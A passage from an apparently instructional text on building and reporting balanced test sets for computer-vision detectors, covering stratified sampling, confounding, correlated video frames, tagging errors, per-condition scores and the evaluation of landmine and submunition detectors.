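*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) proposes a method that allows for this uncertainty. After each new label, the method randomly draws a variance for each stratum from the range that the results so far support. It then picks the next image from the stratum where, given those draws, one more label would reduce the overall error most. A stratum with few labels has a wide range, so it still has a chance of being chosen. On a set of online comments stratified by the model's confidence, the method's mean squared error was roughly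 7% to 14% lower than with equal allocation, which narrows the margin of error by about 4% to 7%. Simpler methods that treated the pilot estimates as accurate could do more than ten times worse when the pilot was small.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) used an automatic judge's predictions to decide where human labels would help most. It reports that this reduced mean squared error on one dataset by a modest 3% or 7%, depending on the judge, and warns that the same principle can do harm elsewhere.

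These methods suit a team that has a large pool of unlabelled images, must pay for each label and wants one overall figure for one model. They suit a permanent test set less well, because the best shares for one detector may be wrong for the next. Cost can be a better reason to depart from equal shares. Morikawa and colleagues adjust for it by dividing each stratum's share by the square root of its cost per image. If a night image costs four times as much as a day image, the team would collect half as many night images as the formula would otherwise give.

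### Equal totals can still confound two factors

Suppose that, to save on travel, the team photographs 200 people in the city at night and 200 in the countryside by day. Half of the images are urban and half are taken at night, so both factors are evenly split. The detector finds 70% of the people in the city and 90% in the countryside. The 20-point gap could come from the darkness, the city or both, and no analysis can separate them because every night image is also a city image. Statisticians call such factors confounded.

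The remedy is to cross the factors, which means collecting images for every combination. The same 400 images could make four cells of 100, with results such as these:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| City | 94% | 70% |
| Countryside | 90% | 50% |

In this invented example, night lowers recall by 24 points in the city and 40 in the countryside, an average of 32. The confounded test showed a gap of only 20 points because people were easier to find in the city, which hid part of the effect of darkness.

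The average effect of night has a margin of error of 7.6 points, because all 400 images contribute to it. The crossed design also shows that the effect is 16 points larger in the countryside, but this difference between two differences has a margin of about 15 points. A test set large enough to detect the average effect can therefore easily be too small to show where the effect is largest. Halving the 15-point margin would take four times as many images.

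The same problem arises when builders combine existing data. *RoboGaze* (2026) tests models that generate videos of robots at work. Its recordings of two-armed robots are its longest, so comparing long clips with short ones could have meant comparing robot types. *RoboGaze* avoided this by sampling clips of different lengths within each source.

Computer graphics make it easy to cover every combination of attributes. For *Seeing Is Not Addressing* (2026), researchers rendered 8 shapes in 12 hues and 10 surface patterns, and drew each of the 960 combinations 24 times with different poses, lighting and backgrounds. An object's hue does not predict its shape in the resulting 23,040 images.

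### Three environments, two kinds of light and three camera heights

A 2019 robotics competition fully crossed the kinds of factors that matter to the search team. *The Probabilistic Object Detection Challenge* (Skinner, Hall and colleagues, 2019) asked entrants to find household objects in video and to state how sure they were of each object's identity and position. The researchers made the videos with a game engine, which let them change the lighting while keeping the same rooms and objects. The test set had one video sequence for each of the 18 combinations of three environments, two lighting conditions (day and night) and three camera heights, with 56,513 frames in total.

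Nine sequences are set during the day and nine at night, with the same environments and camera heights in both groups. Researchers can therefore compare day with night without the confounding in the city and countryside example. The smaller validation set had one environment, shown by day and night, and two camera heights. Neither its environment nor its object models appeared in the test set, so entrants could not tune their detectors to the test rooms.

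The grid doesn't fully balance the test set. In each sequence, the camera visited one randomly chosen object of each class in a random order, so the day and night videos of an environment may show different objects from different sides. Three environments are also too few to estimate how much performance varies between places. The leaderboard published by Skinner and colleagues gives each entrant a single set of overall scores, so readers can't see the comparisons that the design made possible.

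### How 600 frames can count as 88 images

The margins above assume independent images, which neighbouring frames of a video are not. If the detector misses a hiker under a tree in one frame, it will probably miss the same hiker in the next. The correlation within a sequence, written $\rho$, measures this likeness. It is 0 if two frames from the same sequence are no more alike in their results than frames from different sequences, and 1 if every frame of a sequence gives the same result. With $m$ frames from each sequence and $n$ frames in total, the number of independent images that would give the same margin is

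$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the team's 600 night images are frames from 20 drone videos, 30 from each, with a correlation of 0.2 within each video. They carry as much information as 600 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) = 88 independent images. The margin on night recall is 9.6 points, about the same as with the 90 night images of the proportional test, so the team has lost the whole benefit of equal shares.

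Taking more frames from the same videos would hardly help. With 300 frames from each video, the team would have 6,000 frames equivalent to about 99 independent images, and no number of frames from these videos could raise that figure above 100. Using more videos helps far more. Three frames from each of 200 videos also make 600 frames, but these are equivalent to about 429 independent images, with a margin of 4.3 points.

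At the same correlation, each sequence in the 2019 competition, with about 3,100 frames, would provide only as much information as five independent images. The true number is probably higher, because the camera moves and frames far apart in a long video have less in common. The correlation also varies between detectors, so the team should estimate it from the results or, as Fergus did with contributors to the camera-trap test, recalculate the score many times, each time on a random draw of whole groups. *RoboGaze* does this with its 914 clips, which come from only 194 written instructions, and keeps clips with the same starting conditions together in each draw.

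Builders can also discard near-copies before testing. *PhysEditBench* (2026) tests image editors on computer-generated pictures of rooms. One of its sources provides nine slightly shifted views from each camera position, and the main test uses only the central one. Including the other eight would have made the test set nine times larger but added little information.

Near-copies are common in published tests too. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar the videos and questions were within each of 115 sets of questions about videos. In a typical set, 200 questions had as much variety as 32 completely different ones. This measure is based on the content of the questions, while $\rho$ is based on the results, so the two numbers may differ.

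Repeating a scene can be useful if the repeats fall in different conditions. Another part of *PhysEditBench* shows 25 rooms from 3 camera positions under 6 kinds of lighting, which makes 450 images. Scores from only 25 rooms are weak evidence of how a model performs on rooms in general. But each room appears under every kind of lighting, so differences between rooms cancel out when researchers compare one kind of lighting with another.

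### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Waterbirds, one of the tests of CLIP described above, shows what a balanced test can reveal about a model trained on unbalanced data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by combining photographs of birds with backgrounds of land (forest) or water (lake or sea). The model must classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups.

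In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. Only 56 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, half of the birds of each kind are on land and half are on water. Landbirds still outnumber waterbirds, so the four groups differ in size, but the background no longer predicts the kind of bird.

Sagawa and colleagues balanced the test set because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small for accuracy to be measured precisely. The test set has 5,794 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). If it had kept the training proportions, about 68 images would show a waterbird on land, and an accuracy of 60% on that group would have a margin of error of nearly 12 points. The balanced test set has more than 600 such images, which reduces the margin to less than 4 points.

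The results for each group can be summarised in several ways. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four accuracies. Average accuracy, as Sagawa and colleagues report it, weights each group by its share of the training set, so it estimates performance on new images with the same mix as the training images. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) gives three summaries for one ordinary method of training:

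| Summary | Weights of the groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average with training weights | About 73% landbirds on land, 22% waterbirds on water, 4% landbirds on water, 1% waterbirds on land | 98.1% |
| Average with equal weights | 25% each | 88.1% |
| Worst group | Only the group with the lowest accuracy | 70.7% |

None of these is a forecast for a real site unless its weights match the mix at that site. The training weights come from the 95% that the researchers chose, and a real lake or forest is unlikely to have that exact mix.

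Average and worst-group accuracy can also rank two models in opposite orders. Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method that concentrates on whichever group the model currently does worst on. When they stopped both early, ordinary training had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, while the other method had 93.2% and 86.0%. Someone choosing by average accuracy would have picked the ordinarily trained model, which misclassified over 93% of the images in its worst group.

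Worst-group accuracy tends to reflect bad luck as well as bad performance. Suppose the search team's detector has a true recall of 80% in all 18 cells, with 50 people in each. The lowest measured recall would still be about 70% on average. The team should retest its worst cell with new images before concluding that something is wrong there.

Balance between groups also doesn't ensure balance within them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds but kept the same four groups. Worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most methods, and by about 34.7% for one that had done slightly better than the study's own method on the original test. Similarly, a "forest, night" cell full of people in bright jackets would give a misleading estimate of how well a detector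 finds people in dark ones.

Sagawa and colleagues could fill their rare groups because they made the images themselves. They could not create more examples for a set of sentence pairs, so they moved data from training to testing. This raised the test share from 5% to 30%, which was meant to give each rare group enough test examples.

### When builders cannot fill a cell

A search team may find only 20 usable images of a forest at night with a decoy, no matter how high it sets the quota. Recent benchmarks handle such shortages differently, and each method changes what the scores mean.

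One solution is to relax the rules for scarce cells. Alongside their main benchmark, Song and colleagues built a set of 10,000 video questions spread over 7 groups of video length and 19 types of scene. Equal shares would put about 75 questions in each of the 133 cells, and they call a cell scarce if the pool has fewer than that for it. They normally allow one question per video, but a scarce cell may take up to three per video and is exempt from the limits on similar scenes and similar wording. They record each exception. The extra questions are less independent, so they reduce the cell's margin of error less than the same number of independent questions would.

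Some cells were still nearly empty. The pool contained only three questions about medical or first-aid videos between 10 and 30 minutes long, and the set includes all three. Song and colleagues gave the unused places to other scene types in the same length group. The seven length groups are therefore almost equal, with 1,422 to 1,434 questions each, but the scene types range from 194 to 1,089 questions.

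Scene type is partly confounded with video length. Only 5% of the medical questions concern videos longer than ten minutes, compared with 51% of those about films and television drama. Long videos are harder. On the main benchmark of 840 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 88.7% on videos under 30 seconds and 67.1% on those over ten minutes. A model could therefore score worse on films than on medical scenes just because the film videos are longer, so a fair comparison has to use videos of similar length.

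*PhysEditBench* uses a compromise between equal and proportional shares. Each combination of room type and brightness, or cell, first gets a minimum quota of 8 scenes for one source and 6 for another. The rule divides the rest of the budget in proportion to the square root of the number of scenes available in each cell, and no cell can get more than it has. Suppose three cells have 400, 100 and 9 scenes, the budget is 120 and the minimum is 8. The rule gives them 66, 37 and 9 scenes, which total only 112 because the smallest cell runs out. Proportional shares would give about 94, 24 and 2. The builders say they chose the rule to cover different conditions, not to estimate performance on the whole population.

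*PhysEditBench* drops the dim category from the main results for one of its sources, because that source has very few dark scenes. This is better than reporting a score based on a handful of rooms, but the overall result for that source doesn't measure performance in dim light.

Another option is to merge small cells. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) divides its questions by group of organisms and by taxonomic rank, such as family or species, and compares rare organisms with common ones. If a cell has fewer than six different organisms, the researchers use all groups at that rank as the basis for comparison. If that is still too few, they leave the questions out of this analysis. For the search team, merging forest and farmland at night would give a steadier figure, but it would no longer describe the forest alone.

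Builders can also choose unequal quotas from the start. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Long, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether image generators can show what a camera would see after it moves. Its 1,400 cases cover 9 kinds of movement and 1 to 4 input images, which makes 36 cells. Within each kind of movement, half of the cases have one input image, 35% have two, 10% three and 5% four. The smallest cells contain only six cases, too few to show the effect of extra images. A separate experiment measures that effect by repeating the same cases with different numbers of images.

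Filling a quota doesn't guarantee that every image is usable. Long and colleagues later had to exclude 44 of their 1,400 cases from scoring because a required view had no object that their method could evaluate. If such losses are concentrated in dark or cluttered scenes, cells with equal quotas can end up with different numbers of scored images, so benchmark developers should publish the number scored in each cell.

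*Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a test of models that inspect power lines from drone photographs, was meant to include equal numbers of normal and defective parts. It reports that the test set has 1,255 normal and 766 defective parts, and advises readers to rely on these counts instead of the target. One type of defect, peeling paint, has only four test examples. A model that recognised three of the four would score 75%, but its true accuracy on peeling paint could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%.

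## Tags and per-condition reporting

An image's tags determine which quota it counts towards and, later, which condition's score it affects. If a tag is wrong, the image fills a place in the wrong cell, and the detector's result on it counts towards the wrong condition. Tags come from several sources that fail in different ways, so a good record includes the source of each tag.

### The record of one image

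Suppose the search team's drone photographs a volunteer sitting under a fir tree, a few metres from a stump. The image's record might look like this:

| Field | Value | Source | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Forest 7 | Drone's satellite position | One site gets two names, or two sites share one |
| Sequence and frame | Flight 3, frame 231 | Camera | One flight saved as two files looks like two flights |
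| Time | 14 October, 19:05 | Camera's clock | The clock is in the wrong time zone |
| Height of the sun | 8 degrees below the horizon | Computed from time and place | Any error in the clock carries over |
| Lighting | Night | Rule: sun more than 6 degrees below the horizon | The rule ignores lamps, clouds and trees |
| Average brightness | 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Measured from the pixels | A long exposure makes a dark scene look bright |
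| Environment | Forest | A person | People disagree about clearings and orchards |
| Decoy | Stump, with a box around it | A person | The person overlooks the stump |
| Ground cover | Bare soil | A model | The model mistakes pale rock for snow |

The drone's clock needs the most care because other tags depend on it. At middle latitudes in autumn, the evening sun sinks by about 10 degrees an hour. If the clock was an hour fast, an image tagged as night because the sun was calculated to be 8 degrees below the horizon was actually taken with the sun 2 degrees above it. The same error would affect every image from the flight and could put a whole sequence in the wrong stratum. To guard against this, the team can use the drone to photograph a phone showing the correct time at the start of each flight.

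Each image's record stores the sun's height as well as the tag "night". If the team later decides that night should begin when the sun is 12 degrees below the horizon, a program can retag every image from the stored values.

A program that tags images by measuring their pixels always gives the same image the same tag. In *PhysEditBench*, which tests image editors on pictures of rooms, one of the rules for low light is an average brightness at most half that of a standard mid-grey. An image counts as highlight-heavy if at least 5% of its pixels are close to white. On real photographs, such tags partly describe the camera's exposure, as the four meanings of "night" showed.

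### Tags from people and from models

People are good at recognising what kind of place an image shows, but they draw the boundaries between categories differently. Written definitions with example pictures reduce the disagreement. The team can measure the remaining disagreement by having two people independently tag the same few hundred images.

Models can tag far more images than people can. *PhysEditBench* gave three models several views of each room and asked them to fill in the same form, with "uncertain" as a permitted answer. It kept a tag if at least two models agreed on it, and used a stronger model to decide if all three differed. If each model gets a yes-or-no tag wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But models often make the same mistakes, and a vote can't correct a mistake that two of them share.

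Tagging a test set with models related to those under test is also risky. If both do poorly on the same night images, the tagging model may leave those images out of the night stratum, and the tested model's night score will be too high. Two of the three tagging models, Doubao and Qwen, come from families whose image editors the benchmark also tests. The builders reduced the risk by computing the lighting tags from pixels and using the models' tags mainly to balance and check the selection of rooms.

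They also considered sampling rooms by type of lighting difficulty, but rejected this because the label did not give each room a single, stable value. A room may, for example, have glare from a window in one view and deep shadow in the opposite view. If the room counts under both types, it belongs to two cells and the quotas no longer add up. If its label changes from one tagging run to the next, the test set changes too. For the lighting tests, the builders therefore tag each image from its own pixels alone.

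### How wrong tags shrink a gap

Suppose half of the team's images show day and half show night, and the detector finds 95% of people by day and 70% at night. If 10% of the day images have a night tag and 10% of the night images have a day tag, the measured recalls are

$$\text{day: } 0.9\times 95+0.1\times 70=92.5\%$$

$$\text{night: } 0.9\times 70+0.1\times 95=72.5\%$$

If two groups are the same size and a share $e$ of each is wrongly tagged as the other, the measured gap between them is $1-2e$ times the true gap. When $e$ is 10%, a true gap of 25 points is measured as 20. A team that knows $e$ from a check can divide the measured gap by 0.8 to recover the 25 points, but this also increases the margin of error by a quarter.

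Wrong tags do much more harm when one condition is rare. Suppose a team looks for night images in an archive of 10,000 photographs, of which 500 show night, using a model that mislabels 10% of night images and 10% of day images. The model tags 450 night images correctly, but it also tags 950 of the 9,500 day images as night. Only 32% of the images in the "night" group show night, and the measured night recall is 87%. A person can fix this by checking the 1,400 tagged images, which is far less work than checking all 10,000.

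These calculations assume that the wrongly tagged images are typical of their true group. In practice, many will be borderline images, such as those taken at dusk. If the images that swap groups are all about equally hard, the swap hardly changes the gap.

### WiSARD, BDD100K and camera traps

Existing datasets differ in what they tag and in whether a tag applies to one image or to a whole batch. The table compares two datasets with COCO Camera Traps, a common format for storing camera-trap data.

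| | WiSARD | BDD100K | COCO Camera Traps format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | People in the wilderness, seen from drones | Streets, seen from cars | Animals, seen from fixed cameras |
| Environment | Terrain: forest, fields, rocky, coastal, snow | Scene: city street, highway, residential and others | Location identifier |
| Lighting | Day, night, dawn, dusk | Daytime, night, dawn or dusk | Date and time |
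| Other conditions | Season, camera above or below the trees, person on or off a trail | Weather | None |
| Related images | In the same folder | Share the first part of the file name | Sequence identifier and frame number |
| A tag applies to | A whole folder | One image | One image |

*WiSARD* (Broyles, Hayner and Leung, 2022) describes about 56,000 ordinary and thermal camera images of volunteers at 12 places in Washington State. Tagging whole folders is quick, but some images get the wrong tag if the sun sets during a flight or the drone crosses from a field into a forest.

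The time-of-day tags are uneven, with 35,695 images for day and 1,753 for dawn. The researchers kept five frames from each second of video, so the dawn images amount to about six minutes of footage.

Adding up the tag counts in each category is a quick way to find mistakes. WiSARD's counts for time of day and for season each add up to 54,485, which is 1,457 fewer than the number of images, so some images apparently have no tag. The counts for where the person is add up to 62,955, which is more than the number of images, although each image should have only one of those tags. The tables also list more thermal images than ordinary ones, while the text gives a higher number for ordinary images. Anyone scoring a detector by these tags should first recount them from the files.

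Broyles and colleagues report results separately for the two kinds of camera but not for the tags. Their detector found 84.5% of people in the ordinary images and 95.9% in the thermal ones. A breakdown by time of day would be especially useful for the thermal camera, because people and the ground can look equally warm around dawn and dusk. Dusk may therefore be harder than night, but readers can't tell from the overall figure.

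In BDD100K, the meaning of the weather tag "clear" seems to depend on the time of day. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, a study from the research organisation Fraunhofer, lists the number of images for each combination of tags. About 32% of the daytime training images are tagged "overcast" or "partly cloudy", compared with 0.4% of the night images. Nights are surely not that much clearer than days. Clouds are hard to see in a street photograph taken after dark, so "clear" at night probably means only that no rain, snow or fog is visible. Comparing "clear, day" with "clear, night" therefore doesn't hold the weather fixed.

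BDD100K also allows the value "undefined", and about 12% of its images have undefined weather. Of the 129 training images taken in tunnels, 76 have an undefined time of day. Labelling them this way avoids guessing, but it leaves those images out of any comparison between day and night.

The camera-trap format has no tags for judgments such as "night" or "forest", but it records the date and time, from which a user can calculate the height of the sun. Its location identifier lets researchers keep whole cameras out of the training set, as Beery and colleagues did, and its sequence identifier lets them count a burst of pictures once. To do the same with WiSARD and BDD100K, researchers have to infer some of this information from folders and file names.

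### Using CV-HAZOP to decide what to tag

The team can think of darkness and stumps without help, but it may not think of raindrops on the lens. Zendel and several fellow researchers wanted a systematic way to list such difficulties, so they adapted a method from the chemical industry called a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. Their version for computer vision, CV-HAZOP, works as follows:

1. Follow the light from its source, through the air and off the objects, into the camera and then the software. This gives seven "locations" where information can get lost.
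2. List the parameters that describe each location, such as the transparency of the air or the position of an object. There are 52 in all.
3. Combine each parameter with 17 guide words, such as "more", "less", "faster" and "close". This gives 884 combinations.
4. Ask several experts what each combination could mean and what harm it could do.

For example, "particles" combined with "faster" suggests snow moving fast enough to blur across the picture. "Reflectance" combined with "close" suggests a large mirror whose reflection the software mistakes for a real scene. The first round took a year and produced 947 hazards, and the published list later grew to 1,470.

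For any given task, most entries don't apply. Six experts went through the 947 hazards and kept the 289 that were relevant to stereo vision, which estimates distances from two cameras. They then searched three well-known test sets for those hazards. The street dataset KITTI contained the most, with 76, or about a quarter. The missing hazards included many effects of multiple light sources, fog and faulty sensors. A list like this therefore shows what a test set lacks, which the tags on existing images can't do.

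To check that the hazards matter, the researchers marked where they appear in the images and compared the errors there with errors in randomly placed boxes of the same size. The marked areas generally had more errors. The results for KITTI were erratic, partly because the true distances were often missing in the marked areas. The laser scanner that measured them also fails on reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces.

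A team can't set quotas for every hazard, because ten yes-or-no tags make 1,024 cells. It makes more sense to set quotas for the few factors that matter most and tag the rest, so that the team can examine each tagged factor separately.

### WildDash and its scores for each hazard

Zendel and other colleagues used the list to build WildDash, a test set for segmentation models in driving. They grouped the relevant hazards into ten clusters by visible effect, because a picture often doesn't reveal the cause. Blur, for example, can come from motion or poor focus. They selected about 1,800 candidate frames from dashcam videos on YouTube and rated the severity of each cluster in each frame as "none", "low" or "high". The final benchmark has 141 ordinary test images and 15 negative ones.

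The table shows some of the 2018 results for a model trained on street images from around the world. The score is the average intersection over union, from 0 to 100.

| Hazard | None | Low | High | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| Car's own bonnet in view | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 0.32 |
| Road covered, for example by snow | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 |
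| Fog, rain or snow in the air | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 |

The impact is meant to show the share of the score lost to a hazard. For overexposure, it is 1 − 17.0/32.2 = 0.47. The published values match 1 minus the ratio of the lower of the "low" and "high" scores to the higher of the "none" and "low" scores. This result can never be negative, so chance differences will make a harmless hazard look slightly harmful. Covered roads have an impact of 0.08, even though the model did better on images with heavily covered roads than on those with none. The three scores are more informative than the impact alone, and adding the number of images behind each score would make them more so.

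The groups also overlap. An image without overexposure may still have a dirty windscreen, so the difference between "none" and "high" can reflect other hazards that tend to occur with overexposure. The effect of fog, rain and snow may be small because a single tag covers both thick fog and a few snowflakes. The builders planned to split that tag in two.

WildDash's negative images test whether a model recognises when it should not give an answer. They include an aquarium, a close-up of an anthill, pure image noise and a street scene turned upside down. A model gets credit for marking such an image as invalid. It also gets credit for correct labels on the upside-down street, where the usual labels still apply. The model in the table scored 27.4 on the negative images and 29.8 on the benchmark. A model trained only on Cityscapes, which shows ordinary daytime streets, scored 7.2 and 15.4. The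 search team's photographs without a person serve a different purpose, because they have a valid answer, "nobody here".

### From the record to the results table

At the team's confidence threshold, the detector draws two boxes on the example image, one around the volunteer and one around the stump. A program compares them with the boxes in the record. It then adds one person found and one false alarm on a decoy to the totals for the cell "forest, night, decoy". After all the images, the results for the forest might look like this:

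| Cell or stratum | People | Found | Recall | 95% range | Decoys with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, day, no decoy | 25 | 23 | 92% | 75–98% | – |
| Forest, day, decoy | 25 | 22 | 88% | 70–96% | 4 of 50 |
| Forest, night, no decoy | 25 | 15 | 60% | 41–77% | – |
| Forest, night, decoy | 25 | 13 | 52% | 33–70% | 11 of 50 |
| Night, all environments | 150 | 102 | 68% | 60–75% | 34 of 150 |

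Each cell has 50 images, half of them with a person. The 95% ranges use Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual one for small groups, and they assume the images are independent. If many frames come from the same flights, the true ranges are wider. The table is good evidence that the detector finds fewer people in the forest at night than by day, but almost no evidence that a decoy makes it miss people, because a difference of two people out of 25 could easily be chance.

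The team should set a minimum cell size before it sees any scores. A margin of error of 10 points or less requires up to 96 people in a cell, so none of the four forest cells would qualify. The team could collect more images or combine the cells with and without a decoy. It can still report the counts for small cells if it marks them as too small to support a conclusion.

The Fraunhofer researchers used a rule of this kind on BDD100K. They divided the images into six cells, covering three scenes by day and the same three by night, and required at least 200 test images in each cell. They also required at least 1,000 vehicles for results on vehicles and at least 500 people for results on people.

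| Cell | Test images | Vehicles | People | Large enough for people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, day | 3,067 | 36,683 | 8,817 | Yes |
| City, night | 2,582 | 25,568 | 2,813 | Yes |
| Highway, day | 1,290 | 13,774 | 375 | No |
| Highway, night | 1,007 | 7,732 | 94 | No |
| Residential, day | 862 | 11,158 | 612 | Yes |
| Residential, night | 279 | 3,189 | 55 | No |

All six cells had enough vehicles, but only three had enough people. The nighttime highway cell has more images than the daytime residential cell but contains only 94 people. For recall, the number of targets matters more than the number of images. The researchers still published the results for people in the other three cells, but marked them and left them out of the averages.

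They also checked whether related images were in different parts of the data. Up to 48 images share the same first part of their file name, so they treated all images with the same first part as one group. One group appeared in both the official training and validation sets, and they removed its three training images. Without this check, which took little effort, nobody would have known how large the overlap was.

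### The worst cell and the problem of many comparisons

A report should name the lowest-scoring cell that meets the size rule and give its range, because a user who might work in any of the conditions needs to know the worst result. As with worst-group accuracy, the team should retest that cell on new images before reporting its score.

Comparing many cells also produces differences that aren't real. Suppose the detector does equally well in all 18 cells, and the team tests each one against a known overall recall, accepting a 5% chance of a false finding each time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 60%. Comparing every cell with every other takes 153 comparisons, and on average seven or eight would look significant by chance. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, which for 18 comparisons makes each margin of error about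 50% wider.

Choosing the comparisons in advance also helps. The Fraunhofer researchers used vehicles to explore ways of dividing BDD100K, then fixed the six cells before counting people or computing any results for them.

They also measured how much two samples of the same condition differ. Their detector had been trained on COCO, so BDD100K's training and validation images were both new to it. They used a single distance to measure how differently the detector behaved on two sets of images. For vehicles, the largest distance between two samples of the same weather and time of day was 0.44. The distance from clear days to overcast, rainy or snowy days was 0.41 to 0.50, hardly more than chance, while the distance to night conditions was 1.77 to 2.36. Separate scores for rain and snow by day would therefore have added little information about this detector.

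### One threshold for every condition

A detector's confidence can fall in a difficult condition even if it still ranks people above everything else. At a fixed threshold, it will then miss people whom a lower threshold would have caught. The Fraunhofer researchers measured this with a small YOLO model and 1,650 COCO photographs, to which they applied 17 kinds of artificial damage at three levels of severity. For each kind, they looked for the threshold with the highest F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The fixed threshold in the table, 0.264, worked best on undamaged validation images.

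| Images | Best threshold | F1 at the fixed threshold | F1 at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.272 | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| Strong JPEG compression | 0.161 | 0.516 | 0.538 |
| Blur as if through frosted glass | 0.079 | 0.518 | 0.586 |
| Coarse pixels | 0.048 | 0.354 | 0.410 |

Compression and glass blur look equally harmful at the fixed threshold, but at the best thresholds the detector does clearly better with glass blur. Someone who saw only the third column might conclude that the detector lost the same amount of information in both cases, when part of the loss from glass blur came from a threshold that no longer suited the images.

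The fixed-threshold score is still the right one for a user who can't change the threshold during a search. The best-threshold score shows how much better the detector could do if someone adjusted the threshold for each condition, which requires labelled images from each one. A report can give both scores, or the recall in each condition at the same number of false alarms per image.

The effect was much smaller on real photographs. For vehicles in BDD100K, choosing a separate threshold for each combination of weather and time of day raised F1 by at most 0.014, on clear nights, though the gain for large vehicles on those nights was 0.03. The artificial damage was severe, so a team should check how far its own best thresholds differ before complicating its report with separate ones.

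### Conditions nobody tagged

Tags can reveal a weakness only if someone thought to record the condition that causes it. The volunteers in WiSARD sat, lay down, stood, walked and changed their clothes during the flights, but the dataset has no tags for posture or clothing. Its users can't tell whether a detector misses people lying down unless they tag the images themselves.

The simplest way to find such a condition is to look at the mistakes. In the invented results above, the detector missed 22 of the 50 people in the forest at night. Suppose 14 of those 22 were lying down. To tell whether posture matters, the team also has to check the 28 people the detector found, because most of the volunteers may have been lying down. If only 4 of those 28 were, the recall is 4 out of 18, or 22%, for people lying down and 24 out of 32, or 75%, for everyone else. The team found this pattern by searching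 for one, so it should photograph new volunteers in both postures before it trusts the difference.

Programs can do part of this search, an approach known as slice discovery. A model such as CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists. The program then groups similar images and picks out the groups with unusually many errors, and a person looks for what the images in each group have in common. Some groups share an obvious feature, such as wet leaves, while others have no common feature. The method can also miss a condition that the lists barely reflect, such as the posture of a person who covers only a few pixels.

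The Fraunhofer study mainly aimed to do without tags when the detector is in use. The researchers trained a small additional model, called a monitor, to predict the recall and false alarms to expect in an image's conditions from the detector's internal signals for that image alone. For vehicles in BDD100K, the monitor's error was less than half that of a simple prediction that ignored the image, but for people in the city at night, its error was larger than the simple prediction's.

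A monitor like this could help the team find images that need a new tag, but it is least reliable on conditions missing from its training. When the researchers left out glass blur, the monitor's error in predicting the detector's precision and recall on glass-blurred images was 0.161, compared with 0.099 for assuming average behaviour. The monitor did better than that assumption when they instead left out fog or one kind of image noise, but the team cannot tell from an unlabelled image whether the monitor will do better or worse.

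## Landmine detection: the three factors together

Humanitarian demining is like the search team's problem, but with a smaller target. Drones and robots photograph suspect land, and a detector searches the pictures for mines on the surface so that deminers can decide where to look first. The ground may be gravel, grass or fallen leaves, the light changes through the day, and litter and scrap can look like mines. *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026) compared nine kinds of sensor on a test field seeded with mines and other ordnance. Colour photographs revealed 94.8% of surface items, more than any other sensor, but only 45.4% of targets were distinctive enough to identify uniquely. A detector could therefore mistake many visible mines for something else, or mistake other objects for mines.

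The targets in these tests are replicas or inert mines, which contain no explosive.

### The VFRAME submunition detector

In 2023, Harvey and LeBrun, in *Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance*, described a detector for the 9N235 and the nearly identical 9N210. These are small bombs that rockets scatter in large numbers, and many that landed in Ukraine failed to explode. Harvey's project, VFRAME, built the detector mainly to search photographs and videos that people post online. Too few pictures of the bomb existed to train it, so the builders made their own:

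1. They took about 200 photographs of an inert bomb on a turntable and computed a 3D model from them.
2. They rendered more than 10,000 training images from the model, varying the light, dirt, damage and camera lens.
3. They printed and painted full-size replicas and photographed them outdoors.
4. They tested the detector on photographs of replicas and inert bombs, and on pictures from social media.

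The test set contained 2,099 labelled objects. At a confidence threshold of 0.641, the detector found 2,076 of them, missed 23 and drew 63 false boxes. Its precision and recall were therefore

$$\text{precision}=\frac{2076}{2076+63}=97.1\%\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{2076}{2076+23}=98.9\%$$

and its F1 was

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 2076}{2\times 2076+63+23}=0.98$$

Harvey and LeBrun report the number of objects from each source but not how many of them were missed. The last column of the table gives the lowest possible recall for each source, which assumes that all 23 misses came from that source.

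| Source of the images | Objects | Share of the test set | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas and inert bombs together | 722 | 34.4% | 96.8% |
| Replicas only | 606 | 28.9% | 96.2% |
| Inert bombs only | 727 | 34.6% | 96.8% |
| Social media | 44 | 2.1% | 47.7% |

The detector did well on the first three sources regardless of how its misses were distributed among the sources. On social media pictures, its main intended use, its recall could have been anywhere from 48% to 100% given the same overall result. Even if it found all 44 objects in those pictures, its true recall on such pictures could plausibly be as low as 92%.

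Precision has a similar problem, because all four sources consist of pictures of the bomb or its replica, whereas most pictures in an online archive show neither. An investigator therefore can't use the 63 false boxes to estimate how many false alarms to expect from a million archive pictures.

To test for false alarms, the builders placed landmine replicas among similar-looking objects made of the same material and filmed the scene with a poor camera that blurred the picture. The detector found the replicas and ignored the other objects. This is a good kind of decoy test, but one scene is a small sample. Even if it had contained ten independent decoys, a detector that raises a false alarm on one decoy in four would have had a 6% chance of ignoring all ten.

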